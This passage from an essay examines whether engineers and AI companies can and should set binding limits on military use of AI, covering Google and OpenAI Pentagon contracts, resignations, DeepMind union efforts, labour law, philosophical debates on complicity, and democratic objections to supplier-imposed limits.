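Google's terms were also weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee on domestic surveillance that OpenAI appeared to have. He also read it as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block something lawful the government wants to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses could undermine its guarantee.

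Google conceded less than OpenAI despite having many more protesters. One likely reason is that OpenAI's deal became a public scandal and Google's didn't. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said many colleagues had not heard of the April letter. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had learned from that dispute to close internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. By April Google could also point out that several rivals had accepted the same terms.

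Google still turns down some military work. It stopped bidding for a drone contract after an internal ethics review. But such a review depends on knowing what the customer wants to build, and under the April agreement Google may never be told.

### Resignations

The best-known resignation at OpenAI was Caitlin Kalinowski's, over the company's hastily announced deal. At least four people have left Google and publicly given its military work as a reason.

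Turner left first, and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, followed in June. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that Mayrhofer called his decision "unavoidable". He is a pacifist who had long ago decided not to work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare (Business Today, 2026), so better contract terms might not have kept him. He also complained that nobody at Google was debating the deal or telling staff about it.

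Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in October over Google's oversight of how the Pentagon uses the company's AI. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), he said Google seemed to have no right to veto those uses and little ability to see them. His complaint is close to the demand for binding limits because it concerns oversight rather than military work as such.

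Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, resigned the same month. She had never worked on a military project, and her job was to help electricity grids waste less power. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and formally left in October. By then she had concluded that racing to build general-purpose AI would do harm overall, which no limit on military use could fix.

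None of these departures changed the contract. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated people could leave, but that there were younger applicants to replace them.

Liguori did win a separate concession on former employees' speech. DeepMind's contracts barred researchers from criticising the company for life, and she publicly broke that clause. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. By December the company was considering changing the contracts, which would be safer for staff than a promise not to enforce the clause. This matters for disclosure because former employees are among the few people who can tell the public how a company handles military work, though it does not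 restrict how any army uses AI.

### The union at DeepMind

The staff who remain are trying to get a formal say. Two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, want DeepMind to restore the weapons ban, set up an ethics body and give staff a right to refuse projects. Nolan notes that by May only Communication Workers Union members had voted on the campaign, not DeepMind's staff as a whole.

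DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*. In November, Google let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right of access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). At the start of December, DeepMind's 1,200 London staff expected a vote on recognition soon.

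The unions have a reasonable chance of winning the vote. For applications received since 30 October, they need only a majority of those who vote, according to the British government's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*. If 700 people took part, 351 votes would be enough. The law used to require the support of 40% of the whole group as well, which would have meant 480 votes. If the unions lose, they generally can't apply again for the same group of workers until three years after the authorities accepted their application.

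Winning union recognition would not give DeepMind staff a right to refuse military work. A recognised union can compel an employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Anything else needs the employer's agreement. DeepMind appears to have noticed this early. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that when the company turned the unions down in May, its statement described their request as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), the company now argues that staff can't negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

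DeepMind is right about what the law requires, but the unions could still ask for more and strike if they don't get it. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters and the union has held a proper ballot. A strike for a clause in each employment contract that lets staff decline weapons work is more likely to qualify than a strike to make Google drop the Pentagon as a customer, which might not.

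A precedent for this distinction dates from 1977, when a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that unions can't turn a political dispute into an industrial one just by demanding a contract term, and Parliament has since tightened the definition of a trade dispute. The DeepMind unions would therefore need to show that their members really want the right to refuse for themselves, not as another way to choose Google's customers.

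### Refusing an assignment

An engineer who refuses alone has less protection. In Britain, an employer can usually discipline someone for disobeying a lawful and reasonable instruction. The Equality Act protects people from discrimination over serious philosophical beliefs, which can include pacifism, but an employer may be able to justify requiring the work. An engineer who objects only to the terms of one contract would have a weaker claim than a pacifist. Whistleblowing law protects people who report suspected crimes or dangers, even if they signed a confidentiality clause, but it doesn't protect someone who just thinks a lawful contract is wrong.

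Most American employees can be dismissed for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. The National Labor Relations Act lets them act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, but it has three gaps that matter here:

- It does not clearly cover a protest about a customer unless the workers connect it with their own conditions of employment.
- It generally does not protect people who refuse one task while continuing with the rest of their job, which the law treats as a partial strike. Engineers who together declined only the military part of their work could be safer walking out completely.
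- It excludes supervisors and managers, who probably include most of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter.

A recognised American union would face much the same problem as the one in London. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but the courts mostly leave decisions about what a company sells to management.

Religious objectors are in a stronger position. American employers must accommodate a sincere religious belief unless doing so would impose a substantial cost, and a moral conviction can count if someone holds it as strongly as a religious one. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who left his factory job after a transfer to a department that made tank turrets. Thomas had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, but not the turrets themselves,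 and the court said judges should not call the line he drew unreasonable. The case concerned only state benefits, so the ruling did not require the factory to find him other work.

Some state laws, including California's, also protect employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. These laws are little help to an engineer who objects to work under a contract that allows any lawful use. The engineer would have to show that the particular task broke the law, probably without being allowed to see how the military was using the model.

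So neither country gives engineers a general right to decline military work. They would have to negotiate one, ideally before accepting the job, when they can still turn it down without being disciplined.

### Asking first and objecting afterwards

Few workers have managed to set conditions that early. The table groups the cases by whether people acted before or after their employer or the programme's managers had committed them to the work.

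| Effort | Timing | Support | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence pledge, 1985–86 | Before | About 6,500 academics | Signatories stayed out; the research continued | Until the programme closed, for those who kept to it |
| DeepMind's sale to Google, 2014 | Before | The lab's leaders | Google promised no military or surveillance use | No |
| Maven letter, 2018 | After | About 4,000 | Google left Maven and banned weapons work | Google never rejoined Maven; the ban ended in 2025 |
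| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Before | Over 2,400 people and 160 organisations | Signatories limited only themselves | In dispute at Google since April 2026 |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | After | Nearly 200 | Nothing within three months | Not applicable |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Before | Nearly 1,000 | OpenAI signed, then tightened its surveillance terms | No reported change since March |
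| Turner's framework, 2026 | Before | Turner, with expert advice | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Google staff letter, April 2026 | Mostly before | About 1,000 | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Liguori's public criticism, 2026 | After | One engineer | Google stopped enforcing a gag on UK leavers | Too early to tell |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | After | 98% of one union's voting members | Talks and an expected ballot | Undecided |

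In these cases, asking for limits in advance has not worked better than objecting afterwards. The workers' greatest success, Maven, came after the work had begun. Google's staff asked for limits before the 2026 agreement, but they could not see the draft or find out when the company would sign. They had also already built Gemini, so Google could sell it whether or not they approved.

DeepMind's leaders came closest to making their participation conditional. TIME reported that when Google bought the lab in 2014, they obtained a promise that it would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They got the promise they wanted by asking before they handed over the company, when they had the most leverage, but they had no lasting way to enforce it. The independent ethics board that they hoped would govern the technology met only once. Google replaced it with the AI principles,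 which did not rule out military customers, and in 2021 it turned down the lab's request for more autonomy. By 2024, Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business.

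## Are engineers entitled to set these terms?

Engineers who set conditions on military work usually argue that they would share responsibility for what an army did with their AI, and that they may therefore insist on limits before they help. A critic can accept the first claim but reject the second, arguing that an engineer with moral objections should find another job and leave the rules of war to elected governments.

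### Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener did military research willingly during the Second World War. Soon afterwards, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused and explained why in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that supplying scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it.

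Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere, so he could protest only "pro forma". He did not want to take part, and he published the letter so that other scientists could decide for themselves how to answer similar requests.

Wiener did not offer the company any terms, because he believed that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. This forecast was too sweeping, since armies now also use guided missiles to shoot down missiles headed for cities. A condition on use would have let him help with interceptors and still refuse to help with bombardment.

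### The argument from complicity

Wiener took it for granted that people who supply knowledge share responsibility for how others use it. The philosopher John Forge has spent much of his career defending that step. In an article about the inventor of the AK-47 rifle, Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, calls his main premise the "means principle". Applied to military AI, his argument goes roughly like this:

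1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly give someone the means to do so.
3. An engineer who works on military AI gives an army the means to harm people.
4. The engineer can foresee that the army, or someone who later obtains the work, will harm people without justification.
5. The engineer therefore does wrong, even though other people choose the targets.

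Engineers who ask for binding limits can accept the first three premises. They hope the limits will make the fourth one false.

Forge doubts that anyone can do this for weapons, because weapons research produces designs, which people can copy long after the original emergency. In an exchange with the Australian military ethicist Jai Galliott, he gives the example of the T-34 tank (Galliott and Forge 2021, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Soviet factories were justified in building T-34s to fight the Germans, but Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to suppress uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956.

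The physicist Leo Szilard lost control of his work even sooner. He pushed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would build one first, but Germany had surrendered by the time the American bombs were ready. Szilard and several colleagues asked the government to demonstrate the weapon on an uninhabited island, and the government ignored them.

Forge's position on weapons research has become stricter over time. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allowed exceptions if engineers had "a strong assurance" that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he proposed that scientists work on weapons only while their country faced an immediate threat of attack. They would form a collective, keep the patents and license their designs to the state until the threat had passed. By 2021 he had concluded that a moral person should not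 do weapons research at all.

The 2007 proposal closely resembles conditional participation, though Forge conceded that readers might call it utopian. It is less utopian for AI that the supplier hosts, because the supplier can end an army's access when the war ends. But model weights are as easy to copy as a blueprint, and research methods also spread. If an engineer finds a better way to train models to recognise vehicles in drone footage, colleagues will take that knowledge to their next jobs whatever the contract says.

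### Can helping be a duty?

Refusing to work on weapons can also lead to deaths if it leaves a country less able to defend itself. In 1943 Robert Adair, who later became a physicist, gave up his occupational deferment and asked to join the army. Machine-gun fire ended his service in March 1945. Adair wrote *Defending One's Country Is Moral, Too* (2001) in reply to letters in a physics magazine, one of which had urged scientists to encourage the young to "shun military work".

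Forge accepts that defending people can justify using weapons and even manufacturing them. He objects to designing them, because the designer can't know where the design will end up. His view has the odd implication that the engineers who designed the T-34 did something wrong, while the workers who assembled it in 1942 did not.

Forge can hold this view because he believes people are not to blame for failing to prevent harm. Galliott disagrees, arguing that people with more power and resources have a greater obligation to act, and that engineers who walk away from weapons design have not taken reasonable action. They could, for example, build a missile that recognises the Red Cross emblem and aborts its strike.

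Forge had already answered this kind of example well in 2007, when he wrote about precision bombs. Pilots will prefer a precise bomb whether they want to spare a hospital or hit it. Software that recognises the Red Cross emblem could likewise help an army find hospitals to attack. Forge also denies that any weapon is purely defensive. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it could also let that country strike first and then stop any missiles the enemy had left to fire back.

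These are reasons to care about who uses the technology and under what rules, but they don't show that nobody should build it. An engineer could agree to work on Galliott's missile if the contract forbade disabling the abort function and someone outside the army could check that this rule was followed.

Some executives go further than Galliott and say that technologists owe their country military work. In April 2026 Palantir published a 22-point manifesto, drawn from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska. According to Fortune (2026), Palantir argues in the manifesto that Silicon Valley could not have succeeded without the United States and has a "moral debt" to repay.

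Even if engineers do owe such a debt, that doesn't mean they must accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. They could meet it by working on missile defence or, like Adair, by joining the army. Galliott argues that a designer may sometimes be wrong to refuse something everyone else has approved. But the public can't have approved the terms of a classified contract it has never seen, so an engineer who asks the government to publish the limits is asking for something Galliott's argument requires.

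Conscription is a harder comparison for engineers who set conditions. American law has long exempted conscientious objectors from combat, but in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers only people who oppose all war, not those who object to a particular war. Engineers who accept missile defence and refuse mass surveillance would fail that test. But the test is for citizens whom the state is forcing to fight, and no American law currently drafts people to write software, so an engineer doesn't need to prove that the work is wrong to turn down the job.

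### Foresight, distance and power

Fichtelberg (2006) argues that engineers who take the job have a "second order responsibility" for what happens next, similar to that of an accessory to a crime. He applies just war theory, which covers when a country may go to war and how its soldiers may fight, to engineers in the arms industry. His position falls between Forge's and that of people who blame only the soldiers.

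Fichtelberg blames engineers who design weapons that nobody could use morally, such as biological weapons, but he does not blame an engineer when soldiers turn a normal weapon on civilians. He places "morally mixed" weapons between these two cases. These weapons, such as landmines, have a few acceptable uses and many bad ones. Software that proposes targets seems to belong in this middle group, because the same program might be acceptable at 600 targets a day and reckless at 6,000. Engineers who work on such software should ask which use is likely.

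Distance from the battlefield does little to reduce engineers' responsibility for how their work is used. Fichtelberg points out that someone who knowingly sells weapons to a street gang is partly responsible for the violence, even if the gang picks the victims. An engineer in California may also know more about a model's errors than the officer who relies on it.

Foreseeability matters more, but it can't be enough by itself. Galliott points out that car designers know cars will kill people. Forge replies that killing is not what a car is for. He distinguishes an artefact's primary purpose, which the designer intends, from secondary uses that happen by chance, such as a terrorist driving a truck into a crowd. The distinction works for trucks, but general-purpose AI fits neither category well. Nobody trained Gemini mainly to choose targets, but targeting is not a chance use if Google signs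 a contract with an army that plans to use AI for it.

Engineers also differ in how much they can do about the uses they foresee:

- Someone who trains a general-purpose model can predict that some army will use it for targeting, but has little influence over how.
- Someone whom the company posts to a military command may see the targeting software in use, and could redesign the screen so that officers notice when footage is out of date.
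- A chief executive can refuse the contract, even if secrecy later prevents the company from seeing what the army does.

Of the three, the chief executive is the most responsible for the contract's terms, and the engineer at the command is the most responsible for a misleading screen. The person who trained the model is responsible for less, but can still ask about the contract, object to it or leave. Foresight is what makes engineers responsible at all, and their power to change the outcome determines how much they have to do about it. Distance matters mainly because it tends to reduce both foresight and power.

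Engineers often lack the information to foresee how their work will be used. In the ACLU's *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), a former employee of the AI company Clarifai described asking the chief executive to sign the pledge against autonomous weapons. The chief executive instead told the whole company that he was willing to sell the technology for such weapons to the government. The employee resigned, and wrote that Project Maven might only count objects in drone footage or might guide autonomous killer drones, and that there was "absolutely no way for a tech worker to tell".

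Not knowing is a reasonable excuse for someone who asked and got a misleading answer, but a weaker one for someone who never asked or who kept working after the employer refused to say. This is a good moral argument for demanding disclosure. Engineers who know the limits and can see whether the buyer obeys them can judge much better whether they are helping to do wrong.

Limits on use mostly concern how an army fights, so they don't ensure that its cause is just. An army could put a careful, accountable officer in charge of every strike and still be fighting a war of conquest. Forge's 2004 test required a just cause as well as just means. An engineer who accepts that test would also need limits on who can buy the AI, or a right to stop work if the buyer starts an unjust war.

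### Should elected governments decide?

Even if engineers share some responsibility, it doesn't follow that they should help to write an army's rules. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, thinks such decisions should stay "in the hands of the people", according to *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). He says that anyone who wants defence companies to go beyond the law is asking for a "corporatocracy". He applies this to sales as well as uses, and says he will follow the US government's decisions about whom he can sell to.

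Luckey also has an argument about definitions, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length. If a supplier bans autonomous weapons except for defence, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. Luckey gives the example of an aircraft carrier group stationed off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. If the group shoots down a missile there, it could be defending itself or taking part in an attack. If the supplier decides which it is, its executives are making military policy, and voters can't remove them.

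This objection is serious, and it holds even if the government is foolish and the supplier is wise. Decisions about whom an army may watch or kill affect everyone, so voters should be able to replace the people who make them. Voters don't have that power over a supplier, even one with good intentions. The problem is worse if the army depends on one supplier, because the government then can't easily switch to another.

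Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey and argues more bluntly that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, no government will tolerate a private company that controls it independently. The podcast host Rob Wiblin replies that this confuses what powerful governments are likely to do with what they are entitled to do (Wiblin 2026). Wiblin is right, because a dictatorship would be just as unwilling to tolerate a rival. Thompson's prediction may help an engineer estimate the risks of refusing, but it does not show that refusing is undemocratic.

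### Refusing to work is different from giving orders

Wiblin also thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean both that elected leaders should command the army and that private citizens should do whatever work those leaders want. Democracies need the first, but a state that compels people to work on projects they oppose is behaving more like North Korea. Wiblin accepts that the government may prefer a supplier with fewer conditions. Anthropic conceded this too during its dispute, when it said that choosing contractors was the department's prerogative.

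This reply works very well for an individual engineer. If one person declines to build a targeting system, the army can hire someone else, and no general has to obey the engineer. The reply works less well for a company that has no close competitor. When Claude was the only leading model on classified networks, Anthropic's refusal could disrupt operations in a way that no single employee's could. A refusal could also be that disruptive if nearly every engineer with a rare skill made the same demand.

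Even then, the government could train its own specialists, pay more, or ask the legislature for powers to compel supply. An army under someone else's command does not have these options. After Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. This weakens Luckey's claim that the withdrawal pointed towards a world in which technology executives had more power over foreign policy than the president.

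Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll undermines the idea that "the people" oppose such restrictions. But it doesn't give a company a mandate, and Luckey could reply that voters who want restrictions should elect legislators who will pass them.

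### When the law falls behind

Anthropic defended its surveillance ban partly by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. Thompson shares this worry. He calls AI a "friction solvent" and accepts that many older safeguards worked mainly because surveillance was laborious. But he wants new laws and accountable oversight because he does not want an unelected executive to decide.

It can be hard to tell whether the law has fallen behind or legislators have chosen to leave it alone. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data without a warrant, but the Senate did not vote on the bill before that Congress ended. Supporters could call this delay, while opponents could say the bill had failed to win enough support. A supplier that bans the practice anyway is taking a side in an unresolved political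 dispute.

Taking a side in a political dispute doesn't make the ban illegitimate, since companies and citizens do so all the time. But "the law is out of date" is a better argument for a temporary limit than for a permanent one, so the supplier could promise to reconsider once Congress has voted on the question.

Engineers who demand a statute have an easier case, because they are asking elected representatives to decide. The former Clarifai employee, for example, wanted policymakers to promise to stop pursuing autonomous weapons and to work for an international ban. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has mocked people for wanting government control of AI and then opposing it in Anthropic's case. Wiblin answers that someone can support giving a fire chief the power to close streets for safety and still object if the chief closes them to demand bribes.

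Luckey might still object that engineers with scarce skills are using their labour to pressure Congress. They are, and an AI researcher has more leverage than a bus driver. But defence companies also lobby Congress, often with far more money. The pressure would become undemocratic if engineers sabotaged a system after losing the vote, but they could keep refusing to build it and still respect the decision.

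### Critics who distrust both sides

Some critics of company limits are equally wary of leaving the matter to the Pentagon. Gantt agrees with Anthropic's two red lines and calls the government's response a "brazen abuse of power", but says the lines were not Anthropic's to draw. He describes this as "reverse regulation", in which private firms regulate the government. He considers it a greater threat to democracy than ordinary lobbying, because an oil company that lobbies Congress openly pursues its own interests, while Anthropic claims to act for everyone, which is the job of elected representatives.

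This comparison is too harsh. A lobbyist may persuade Congress to change a law that binds the whole country, while Anthropic's terms applied only to customers who signed them. Gantt argues more convincingly that if a private contract hides the Pentagon's failure to write rules for autonomous weapons, voters can't hold that failure against the administration.

Tillipman is more concerned about who interprets the limits, and would rather Congress and the courts did this than suppliers or the Pentagon. Sam Altman described the government's position to OpenAI's staff as "You do not get to make operational decisions."

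Altman's rule is reasonable for operations, but it doesn't justify making the executive the only judge of its own limits. The executive often keeps its lawyers' readings of the law secret, and voters can't punish a decision they don't know about. People who want military AI to be "in the hands of the people" therefore have a strong reason to support engineers who demand public limits.

### Which conditions give suppliers too much power?

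Luckey's objection is strongest against a supplier that approves or forbids particular operations. If a commander has to call a company for permission to intercept a missile, the company is making a military decision. An engineer who objects to a bombing raid may resign, but should not expect a say in later raids.

The objection is weaker when a company interprets a general rule, but it still applies. Under the Turner framework, the supplier's own reviewers would judge whether officers had enough time to assess each target. Even if they judged well, a private company's employees would be telling an army how fast it could fight. Giving the framework's neutral auditor the final say on disputed cases would answer much of the objection.

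A published rule that both sides agree on in advance gives the supplier far less power. Elected officials, or people who answer to them, decide whether to sign it, and voters can read it. A later government inherits the contract but can end it early or let it expire. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such a rule as a check on a less scrupulous successor.

Careful drafting can also avoid some of the problems with definitions that Luckey raises. A rule that exempts "defensive operations" would require someone to decide whether a carrier group off a coast was there to defend or to threaten. An exemption for intercepting incoming missiles would let the crew fire without settling that question. Some ambiguity would remain, as it does in the laws of war, but armies still follow written rules.

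Limits on buyers need separate treatment because an American company that refuses to supply a foreign dictatorship, unlike one that refuses to supply the Pentagon, is not refusing an elected government. An American export licence permits a sale but does not order the company to make it, so refusing the sale normally doesn't interfere with the president's authority. It could interfere with foreign policy if an ally under attack depended on that one supplier, which is a reason to agree on the grounds for withdrawal before the sale.

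Requiring disclosure takes no military decision away from the government, and neither does an individual engineer's refusal to work. Officials can still withhold details that would help an enemy, and the public can see the general limits they have accepted. Companies bear more responsibility because they can stop a whole army from using a product, so they should leave operations to commanders and disputes over what the limits mean to an independent party.

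## Does refusing to work change what gets built?

Engineers may be entitled to set conditions on their work and still achieve nothing by doing so. An army has a reason to accept limits only if going without the engineers would be worse for it than the limits would be. That depends on when the engineers refuse and who can replace them.

### Why it matters when engineers refuse

An army needs engineers to build a new targeting system, so resignations during development can delay the whole project. Once the system is running, the army may be able to use it for months or years without the people who built it, and resignations at that stage delay only the next update.

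An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of refusals could matter. Suppose the army would lose 6 units by accepting limits, where a unit might be a week's delay or a million dollars. It loses 1 unit for each engineer who refuses before the system is complete, and 0.2 for each one who refuses afterwards. The army gives in when it would lose more from the refusals than from the limits. That takes seven refusals before completion, for a loss of 7 units, but 31 afterwards, for a loss of 6.2.

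Now suppose the employer finds equally good replacements for half of the people who refuse. Each refusal before completion then costs the army only 0.5 units on average, so it takes 13. In general, the number of refusals has to be greater than

L / (c × (1 − r))

where L is the cost of accepting the limits, c is the cost of one refusal if nobody fills the gap, and r is the share of refusers whom the employer replaces.

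| Share of refusers replaced | Refusals needed before completion | Refusals needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 31 |
| Half | 13 | 61 |
| Nine in ten | 61 | 301 |

Support across companies matters because the replacements for engineers who refuse often work for a competitor, and the army can also move the whole contract there. If the competitor's engineers set the same condition, fewer replacements are available. In the illustration, cutting the share replaced from nine in ten to half helps about as much as refusing before completion rather than after.

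Real refusals differ in how much they hurt an employer. Turner guessed that Google would not care about losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace, or even Jeff Dean alone. He also thought large groups were vulnerable because managers can offer a few members a bonus to stay, leaving the rest unsure who is still committed.

A company can also keep its leverage after it has delivered its technology. Claude was already running on classified networks in February 2026, when a defence official said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic because "we need them and we need them now" (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's leverage lasted only until the Pentagon had moved to other suppliers.

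With general-purpose models, engineers have another chance to refuse before each new version is finished. But limits may be harder to win the second time. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that contracts without firm limits could become normal and then be much harder to tighten. In the illustration, the army's loss from accepting limits would rise above 6 because it had built its procedures around having none.

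Past campaigns don't settle whether early refusals work better than later ones. A fairer test would compare similar suppliers, some where engineers set terms before a contract was signed and others where they waited until renewal.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Few engineers want to be the first of seven to refuse. If only three refuse, they may lose their jobs while the army loses 3 units and still rejects the limits. A threshold pledge reduces this risk because each engineer promises to refuse only if enough others sign.

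*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies the idea to AI research in general. Signatories would stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months once enough employees at each leading company had signed. The plan starts with a survey to find out which version people might accept. A website would then publish the number of signatories at each company, without naming the companies, so that people could see the threshold approaching and prepare.

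Engineers who want limits on military AI would need a pledge worded differently from the proposal's. A government can wait out a pause that ends on a fixed date, so the engineers should instead promise to withhold particular work until the buyer signs published terms. They should also choose carefully which companies the pledge covers. The proposal lists seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff may risk more than their jobs. If a pledge about a Pentagon contract required signatures from DeepSeek, too few signatures in China could block it, even though DeepSeek was never going to take the contract.

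A threshold means that no engineer has to act alone, but acting still carries risks. Engineers in the United States on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. The proposal would let signatories keep coming to work and do only safety research, which American labour law might treat as an unprotected partial strike. The organisers would also have to confirm that signatories worked at each company without exposing them to their employers, and every way of checking a work email address carries some risk. Some people might sign only because they expected the threshold never to be reached. A fund to replace lost pay would make signatories' promises more believable.

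AI company staff can organise across employers. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 of them signed a letter in July 2026 about being able to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it, so the signatures are weak evidence of how many people would act against their employers' wishes.

A pact between the companies would carry more legal risk. The February letter on military AI asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together", Axios reported. But American competition law restricts joint refusals to deal. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The city agreed within weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal. A court might also object if AI companies jointly refused to sell without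 safeguards, even though they would not be asking for more money. Employees have more freedom to act together, at least over their own working conditions.

### If someone less careful takes the job

Refusing to work on a system can make it more dangerous if less careful engineers take over. Suppose seven engineers who worry about civilian deaths leave a targeting project, and the seven who replace them never ask about civilians. The army gets its system slightly late, and nobody on the team argues that it should warn users when the footage is old.

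Companies that refuse can also be replaced. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with suppliers that accepted its terms, which took about seven months. A delay like that is useful if legislators or the public act in the meantime, but otherwise the refusal mostly changes which companies get paid.

The best evidence on this objection is the terms of the replacement supplier's contract. The refusal worked if the new supplier has to accept the limits the first one wanted, even though the first lost the sale, and failed if the new supplier starts quickly on weaker terms. For individual engineers, the evidence would be the employer's records of how long each vacancy lasted, how much more the replacement cost and whether the system made more mistakes afterwards.

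### If rival states gain

Opponents of refusing also argue that Chinese or Russian engineers won't set similar conditions, so those countries' armies will get ahead. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made a version of this argument in 2017. He thought arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security, and that activism against vital weapons would probably fail.

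The spread of autonomous weapons supports part of his argument, because engineers at one American company can't prevent it by refusing to work. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) cite at least 24 models of loitering munition (drones that circle until they find something to attack) across 16 countries. They consider it inevitable that such weapons will be available worldwide.

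Engineers can still ask for limits that would barely weaken the military in a war. The Chinese army gains nothing when the Pentagon agrees not to profile American protesters. A limit on the speed of targeting is harder to defend, because an army that takes ten minutes over each target might lose to one that takes ten seconds. The Pentagon could measure how much such a limit weakens its forces by running the same exercise with and without it. It could also test whether extra officers would make up for the lost speed, in which case the real cost of the limit may be the money spent hiring them.

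The Future of Life Institute argues in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that a country can keep up in an arms race and still lose, if the competition makes war more likely for both sides. The institute thinks this race is avoidable, partly because most AI researchers oppose it and the weapons have little public support. That seems optimistic about countries where researchers and the public have little influence over the army.

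Restraint is easier if each side can check on the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile gave off. No instrument can do this for software, and an army can replace a model minutes after an inspector leaves. The treaty against biological weapons has a similar problem and still has no formal verification system after decades of talks.

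So American engineers shouldn't expect that refusing to work will restrain China. Their case is strongest for limits that would be worth having even if no other country adopted them. To show that restraint spreads, they would need evidence that a rival had changed its weapons or rules in response, and outsiders can't get that evidence without better verification methods.

### What careful engineers could do by staying

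Bogosian also wanted engineers to work with the military instead of trying to ban its weapons. He expected armies to demand more safety and reliability from machines that kill than anyone else would demand of AI, and thought the resulting tests and standards could also help civilian AI. He disclosed that he had just begun work on a research proposal for the US Army.

Engineers who stay have some influence, but how much depends on their authority. Someone who can see test results and delay a release may prevent deaths. Google's AI researchers had no such authority over the April agreement. Engineers can test their influence by asking for something specific, such as a display that shows how old the footage is, and setting a deadline for an answer. If several reasonable requests fail, improving things from inside is no longer a good reason to stay.

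Nobody seems to have good data on how often such requests succeed. Google's withdrawal from a drone contract after an ethics review is one encouraging case. The yearly count of overruled reviewers in Turner's framework would provide more data.

Engineers can also help without building weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, want AI researchers to develop tools for verifying arms control agreements. One such tool could be a tamper-resistant system that monitors how much computing power each country uses to develop military AI. This would help only if computing power predicts dangerous abilities, so they propose to study whether it does.

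A related objection is that weapons will be less reliable if the best engineers refuse to work on them. This is a strong argument for continuing to test a system that an army already uses. An engineer could keep testing it and fixing dangerous faults while refusing to add new abilities.

For new weapons, it is less clear that reliability saves lives overall. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that machines make it politically easier to start a war because fewer of the attacker's soldiers die. Better machines would make it easier still, even if each war killed fewer civilians. Assuming that half of the people killed in war are civilians, Bogosian calculated that replacing soldiers with robots would increase total deaths only if governments considered the extra cost of losing soldiers instead of machines to be more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought total deaths could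 rise or fall, and nobody seems to have measured the actual share.

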